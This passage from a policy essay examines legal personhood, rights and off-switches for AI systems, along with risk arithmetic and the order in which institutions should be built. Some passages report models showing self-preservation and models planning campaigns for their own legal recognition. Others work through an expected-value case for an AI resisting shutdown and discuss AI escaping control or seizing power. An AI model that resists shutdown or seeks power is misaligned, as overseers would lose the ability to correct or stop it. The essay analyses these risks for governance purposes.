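The comparison with war fits weak systems badly. A developer who deletes a typical model today is almost certain to succeed and loses little beyond the model itself. Such a first strike becomes dangerous only when the system might survive it and do damage in return.

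Both sides of a conflict might also be human. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to countries, and claims that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Salib and Goldstein point out that AI systems could come into conflict even if each did exactly what its owners wanted, because the owners might be enemies. Giving AI systems bank accounts would do little to reduce either danger.

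### Danger from capability, and danger after autonomy

These examples suggest that the danger depends more on what a system can do than on its legal status. Salib and Goldstein would give rights to systems with what they call moderate power, meaning systems that have some chance of escaping human control but would suffer real losses in a conflict.

On this view, the most dangerous period begins when systems become moderately powerful, whether or not the law has changed. A weak bookkeeping program with its own bank account mainly endangers its clients, while a highly capable system could endanger everyone, even with no rights and a full-time supervisor. The attack on Hugging Face suggests this on a smaller scale.

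Salib and Goldstein add that safety depends on the gap between AI and human capabilities, so humans can make themselves safer by improving their defences. An off switch that reached every copy of a dangerous system would be ideal, but they think even an unreliable one would help, because it would make an attack more costly for the AI, which is like raising *c* in Fearon's model.

Others expect the greatest danger to come after AI systems gain autonomy. *AI, Strategic Misalignment, and Paths to Legal Autonomy* argues that an AI system could use each new legal right to get the next one, by lobbying, suing through human allies or exploiting ambiguous statutes. The paper's examples of existing footholds are laws in Wyoming, Tennessee, Vermont and Utah that let blockchain software register as a kind of company. Utah has also banned AI personhood, so a legislature can close one route while leaving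 another partly open.

The essay describes an informal experiment with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. When asked how they would seek more legal recognition, all three chose full legal personhood. They agreed that this was too ambitious when they criticised one another's plans, but then settled on a joint strategy and drafted a court petition. This is some evidence that models could help with such a campaign, but not that they want one, because they were asked to plan it.

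Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI system might use a peace built on rights to become unbeatable. In that case, the transition would look safe and the disaster would come later. *Beyond Control*, a post, advocates a "social contract" with AI systems. A response to it accepts that the autonomy of such beings probably deserves respect once they exist, but denies that this makes it wise to create them or to let them claim most of the universe's resources.

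### Yearly risk and total risk

"The most dangerous phase" can mean the phase with the highest risk per year or the one with the highest risk overall. Suppose the transition lasts 5 years and carries a 2% risk of catastrophe each year. The period of settled autonomy that follows carries only 0.2% a year but lasts 100 years. If the risk in each year is independent, the totals are

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

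1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Each year of the transition is ten times as dangerous as a later year, but the later period is more dangerous in total because it lasts longer than about 50 years, the length at which the totals would be equal. The yearly figure is more useful for deciding where to put inspectors next year, and the total is more useful for deciding whether to permit self-owning AI at all.

The distinction also affects how quickly the transition should happen. A legislature might shorten it by rushing to adopt weak institutions, or lengthen it to build better ones. The table compares three invented plans. Each has a yearly risk of 2% during the transition, which is followed by a century of autonomy.

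| Plan | Length of transition | Transition risk | Later yearly risk | Later risk over 100 years | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed | 3 years | 6% | 0.3% | 26% | 30% |
| Middle | 5 years | 10% | 0.2% | 18% | 26% |
| Slow | 10 years | 18% | 0.1% | 10% | 26% |

The rushed plan has the lowest risk during the transition but the highest total risk. The slow plan halves the later risk compared with the middle plan, but its five extra years of transition, at 2% risk a year, cancel that benefit. The slow plan would have a lower total risk than the middle plan if legislators could also make the transition safer, for example by limiting what unsupervised agents may do during it.

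Nobody knows the real percentages. Assuming a constant yearly risk is reasonable for accidents, but it fits gradual disempowerment badly, because each year's loss of influence makes the next year's loss harder to resist.

These calculations also depend on the transition ending. Lopez expects AI systems with their own legal status to become normal between 2030 and 2035, which looks very optimistic given that some American states are banning AI personhood. If companies keep reducing supervision while legislatures neither recognise independent AI systems nor make owners and developers pay for the harm, the transition could continue. At 2% a year, the risk over 50 years would be about 64%.

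## In what order should the institutions be built?

If the transition could last for decades, legislators have good reason to start building institutions now. Most proposals follow one of four strategies: forbid AI personhood, test AI-managed companies in a sandbox, grant legal status in steps, or grant private-law rights early. Each strategy requires different institutions to be in place first, and some strategies would be much harder to reverse than others.

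### Forbid AI personhood

Supporters of a ban want a human, or a human-owned company, to be responsible for everything an AI system does. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called for a worldwide ban at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) also calls for a ban. Groups as different as the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Pause AI support the declaration. Hoel and Aguirre likewise want natural persons to stay in control.

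This strategy needs the least new law, because contract and liability rules already apply to the person behind the agent. It still needs a way to trace agents whose users are anonymous, and it needs owners to have enough money to pay for the harm their agents cause. Supporters want the ban to be permanent, so there is no next step. But a legislature could repeal the ban without compensating anyone, because no AI system would have acquired property in the meantime.

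The Future of Citizenship newsletter post *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood* agrees with Harari that AI fits company law badly, since a company is a group of humans, and asks what he would do instead. In the Middle Ages, people could blame a bale of hay that fell on someone's head, whereas modern law blames the owner. The post calls AI "an intelligent, autonomous bale of hay". Supporters of a ban could answer that developer liability and compulsory insurance would pay most victims without granting AI legal personhood. These remedies would help less when nobody can find the owner or the developer.

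### Test AI-managed companies

Supporters of Delaware's sandbox expect autonomous commerce to happen anyway and would rather it happen under supervision. They first need a statute, a committee willing to turn applicants away, and agents that stop when told to. If the test goes well, the next step would be to make AICs permanent. It would be wise to decide beforehand how to judge the test, for example by the number of unpaid claims and by unannounced checks of whether members can stop their agents.

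A short test can reveal only common problems. Suppose 50 AICs each trade for two years. If each has a 5% chance per year of causing a loss it cannot pay, at least one such loss is almost certain during the test. If the chance is 0.1%, there is a 90% probability that no such loss occurs and the test looks like a success. At that same rate, 1,000 AICs in permanent operation would cause about one such loss every year.

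The sandbox is fairly easy to undo, because the law would expire unless legislators renewed it. Any unpaid debts would remain.

### Grant status in steps

Brensing (2026) argues in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* that legislators should not wait to find out whether AI systems are conscious. He considers denying legal status to a system that merits it much worse than granting it to one that doesn't. In his view, a mistaken grant wastes money and creates claims that are expensive to cancel, while a mistaken denial could cause suffering and, if the system is powerful, provoke it to act against humans. This ranking is debatable, because a deceptive system could also do irreversible damage with a status it received too early.

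In his design, an AI system runs an operating company, which can own assets and make contracts. A holding company, controlled by a human, owns and directs the operating company and can veto its decisions or shut it down. The AI system is not a legal person, so this is an AI-managed company with extra safeguards, including quarterly public reports and yearly audits. A pilot in Cyprus is under development.

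Brensing is more specific about what would end the experiment than about what would advance it. A violation of human rights or a serious security breach would immediately suspend the AI system's control. Persistent losses or a change in the law would lead to a review. To decide which systems need a legal status, he lists eleven signs of autonomy, such as setting sub-goals, planning over long periods and correcting errors. Dana's bookkeeping agent arguably shows several of these already. The signs measure what a system can do, but they are only weak evidence of whether it pays its debts.

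Tying status to capability would also reward developers for releasing more autonomous systems, which was the objection to Banteka's sliding scale. A record of honoured contracts and obeyed shutdown orders would be a better condition for the next step, although a patient system could fake that too.

The design is less reversible than it sounds because half of the operating company's net profits would go to research, legal work and political advocacy, including advocacy for recognising AI systems. The more money the company made, the more it would spend on campaigns that could make its status permanent. The design is also less protective than it sounds. Brensing says the holding company bears ultimate liability, but he relies partly on courts setting limited liability aside when owners abuse it. A written guarantee from the holding company would protect the bakery better.

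Legislators could also grant rights one at a time. In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel considers "patchy rights", which are full rights in some areas and none in others. An AI system might be protected from assault but have no right to own property. He finds this more workable than giving a system fractional rights to match the probability that it is a person. Under fractional rights, someone who cheated a "15% person" out of $100 and paid 15% of the usual damages would keep most of the money.

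### Grant private-law rights early

Salib and Goldstein would grant AI systems private-law rights before the systems become dangerous. *Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* (2026) argues more conditionally that "quasi-rights" become a rational way to reduce the risk of conflict if developers keep deploying systems that can threaten or bargain and nobody has a credible way to control them. Legislators could misjudge when to act under either proposal, because the first depends on a forecast of capability and the second on a failure of control.

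Early rights need the most preparation, because courts would have to identify each AI system, recognise its property and enforce judgments against it. They are also the hardest to undo, because a legislature that withdrew them might owe compensation and would give a previously cooperative system the motive for conflict that the rights were meant to remove.

### What exists and what depends on it

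The table shows the position in December 2026. "Proposed" means that someone has published at least an outline.

| Institution | Supervised agent | AI-managed company | Self-owning AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register that identifies the AI system | Proposed | Proposed, though the company itself is registered | Proposed |
| Power to make contracts | Existing, in the owner's name | Existing, in the company's name | Proposed |
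| Title to assets | Existing, held by the owner | Existing, held by the company | Proposed |
| Court that can enforce a judgment | Existing | Existing | Proposed |
| Insurance on the market | Existing, with gaps | Existing, with gaps | Missing |
| Guaranteed minimum for victims | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed |
| Reliable way to stop the system | Existing for simple agents, missing for the most capable | Same as for a supervised agent | Missing |
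| Fair procedure for shutting it down | Not needed | Existing for the company | Proposed |

A register of AI systems comes first, because insurers, banks and courts all depend on it. Liability rules have to exist before liability insurance can, and AI systems have to be legally able to own money before creditors can seize it from them.

Registration and guaranteed compensation should come before any new form of limited liability, which shifts losses from owners to victims as soon as it takes effect. A register limits this by showing when one person controls many companies, and guaranteed compensation ensures that victims get something.

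Suppose a legislature gave Marcus's 100 boiler companies limited liability in 2027 but didn't add a register and a capital requirement until 2030. Over those three years, the expected fire damage would be $3 million, and his companies could expect to pay about $6,000 of it. If the legislature reversed the order, Marcus would have to risk his own money for three years, and he might decide not to start the business. That is a drawback, but unlike the people in his buildings, Marcus can choose whether to take the risk.

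Marcus can already put his agents into ordinary limited companies, so it is too late for legislators to get the order entirely right. But they can still withhold further protections, such as the AIC's shield against agency claims, until the register and the compensation are in place.

All four strategies need a register, a source of compensation and a dependable way to stop agents. None of these makes an AI system a legal person, just as registering a car doesn't make it one. A legislature can therefore set them up before it chooses a strategy.

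### Made by law or recognised by law

How easily a state can take back an AI system's status depends on which kind of person the system is. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes fictional personhood from legal identity. Fictional persons are juristic persons, such as companies, which the law creates and can dissolve. Legal identity is the official recognition, usually through a birth certificate, of a person who exists independently of the law. A government that revoked someone's birth certificate would make their life difficult, but they would still be a person.

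Alexander and colleagues treat the two categories as mutually exclusive. Leibo and colleagues disagree because they think communities confer every kind of personhood, and they see the distinction as left over from the search for essences. Whoever is right, the distinction helps in deciding what to do first. Private-law rights require only fictional personhood, so a legislature can try granting them without claiming that AI systems are a new kind of being.

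Opponents of AI personhood doubt that legislators would stop at company-style personhood. Future of Citizenship's reply to Harari concedes that these opponents "correctly intuit" that it could lead to legal identity.

### Rights with an off-switch

The power to withdraw an AI system's rights gives humans a safeguard if the system is dangerous, but the system has little reason to rely on rights that humans can withdraw whenever they like. In Salib and Goldstein's trading game, even a small yearly risk of losing its rights can make an AI system better off attacking, especially if it trades rarely.

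Several prominent people think safeguards matter more than rights for AI systems. According to The Hans India's *AI Rights Debate*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that advanced models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that giving them rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". He compared giving them rights to granting citizenship to hostile aliens, and wants technical and social safeguards instead.

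Harari describes AI systems as immigrants that can enter any country virtually. According to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, he says countries must decide now, before it is too late, whether to let AI systems own property, sue and run businesses. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* cites a remark from his Davos session with Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, that granting robots rights and then building superintelligence would be "the dumbest thing we've ever done in human history".

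Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, worries about people coming to believe that AI systems are conscious. He has called AI consciousness a "slippery slope to rights, welfare, citizenship" (Fortune, 2025). He predicts that if AI systems persuade people that the systems can suffer, or have a right not to be switched off, human advocates will lobby to protect them (Jamaica Gleaner, 2025).

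In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon reply that a right to exist is compatible with a compulsory off-switch. They distinguish an off-switch, which suspends a system and saves its weights and current state, from a kill switch, which destroys it. Suspension temporarily deprives the system of liberty, which the law already allows for humans in quarantine, psychiatric detention and pretrial custody. Future of Citizenship's *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* similarly argues that if humans can be jailed, AI can be too.

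Under Alexander and Simon's plan, a monitoring program without personhood would immediately suspend a dangerous system. They suggest using Scientist AI, a design Bengio himself proposed, as the monitor. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, and a representative would speak for the suspended system. The government might have to justify keeping the system switched off at regular intervals. They accept that a permanent suspension would amount to deletion.

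American courts already decide how much process someone is due by weighing the interest at stake, the government's interest, and the risk of a mistake, including how much further safeguards would reduce it. This test would probably allow suspending an AI system before a hearing, because the danger is urgent and the system can be restored. Deleting it would need much stronger justification.

The guarantee could also make a system less likely to resist. Suppose an AI system values its future at 100, has a 50% chance of successfully resisting shutdown, and will be deleted if it fails. Resisting is worth 50. If shutdown means deletion, accepting it is worth nothing. If shutdown means suspension, with an 80% chance of being restored and a delay that reduces the future's value by 10%, accepting is worth 72 if humans keep their promise. The system should therefore accept if it is at least about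 69% sure that they will.

This answers Bengio's claim about the law fairly well, but three difficulties remain. Being saved is of little value to an AI system if humans change its goals before restoring it. A system that cared only about finding prime numbers would gain nothing from being restored with a different goal. Alexander and Simon would allow compulsory retraining under close scrutiny by courts, whereas Salib and Goldstein count retraining as an attack.

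The guarantee also might not cover the systems that most need a reason to cooperate. Alexander and Simon would probably require a natural AI person to act morally and keep its promises. They don't think current language models qualify, and they expect a system nobody could align wouldn't either. Humans could then switch such a system off without a hearing, which would give it a strong reason to resist.

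Suleyman's worry is about politics, so a legal argument cannot fully answer it. A government may have the power to suspend a popular AI companion but hesitate if millions of users object.

Alexander and Simon think the problem is already solved for fictional persons, because the state can dissolve them. But dissolution doesn't stop the software, and it would be unusually harsh on a self-owning AI. When an ordinary company closes, its owners receive whatever is left after its debts are paid. A self-owning AI has no owner but itself, so it would lose everything. A legislature could make the right more reliable by listing the grounds for withdrawal, requiring a hearing, and keeping the remaining money in trust in case the system is restored.

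Developers can make a smaller promise now, which is to preserve their models' weights. Anthropic has committed to doing this for every model it releases publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. Preservation gives the models no money or power, so it would be a sensible first step even for people who oppose AI property.

### Caps and expiry dates

A cap on an AI system's assets would limit how much influence it could buy and how much it could save for a conflict. The system could still trade, so it would still have something to lose by attacking. But the cap would have to include computing power, or the system could turn its savings into servers. The cap would also need a register to stop the system from spreading its assets across many companies.

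A cap on an AI system's assets can also keep victims from being fully compensated. If a self-owning AI bookkeeper could hold only $500,000, it could never pay $6 million in damages for applying the wrong tax rate. The cap should therefore exclude insurance and any deposit that only claimants can draw on.

Expiry dates make reversal the default, which is useful when supporters of a new status will have more money each year to defend it. They also create a known last day for trade, while Salib and Goldstein's game assumes there isn't one. An AI system whose rights end on 31 December has less reason to behave well in December. Legislators could reduce this problem by deciding on renewal at least a year in advance. If they chose not to renew, they could ban new contracts but let existing ones finish. The bakery could then still enforce a one-year contract that it signed shortly before the ban.

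### Competition for registrations

Even a careful order of steps could fail if another jurisdiction skips some of them. Suppose one state requires $1 million of capital per AI-managed company and another requires $10,000. Marcus could free up $99 million by registering his 100 companies in the second state. That state would collect $100,000 a year if it charged Delaware's proposed $1,000 per company, even if everyone at risk from his boilers lived elsewhere.

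Brensing chose Cyprus and Malta as possible homes for his companies partly because they allow one company to be the director of another. He expects critics to accuse him of regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing a jurisdiction for its weak rules, and replies that his companies would follow existing law and publish what they do. Others could use the same flexible rules without publishing anything.

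Shipping suggests a better defence than trying to make every jurisdiction adopt the same rules. A country can demand proof of insurance from any ship that enters its ports, wherever it is registered. A state could similarly require an AI-managed company registered elsewhere to identify its agent and prove it can pay claims before doing business with residents. Banks and cloud providers could check the proof, since an agent can cross a border more easily than a ship.

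Bans on AI personhood are also vulnerable to competition from states that allow it. If a self-owning AI bookkeeper from another state cost a bakery in Utah $20,000, Utah's ban might leave the bakery with nobody to sue unless it could find a human or company behind the system. Utah could solve this by letting residents bring claims against the system's assets without giving the system any rights, which would separate two items in the bundle that Leibo and colleagues describe.
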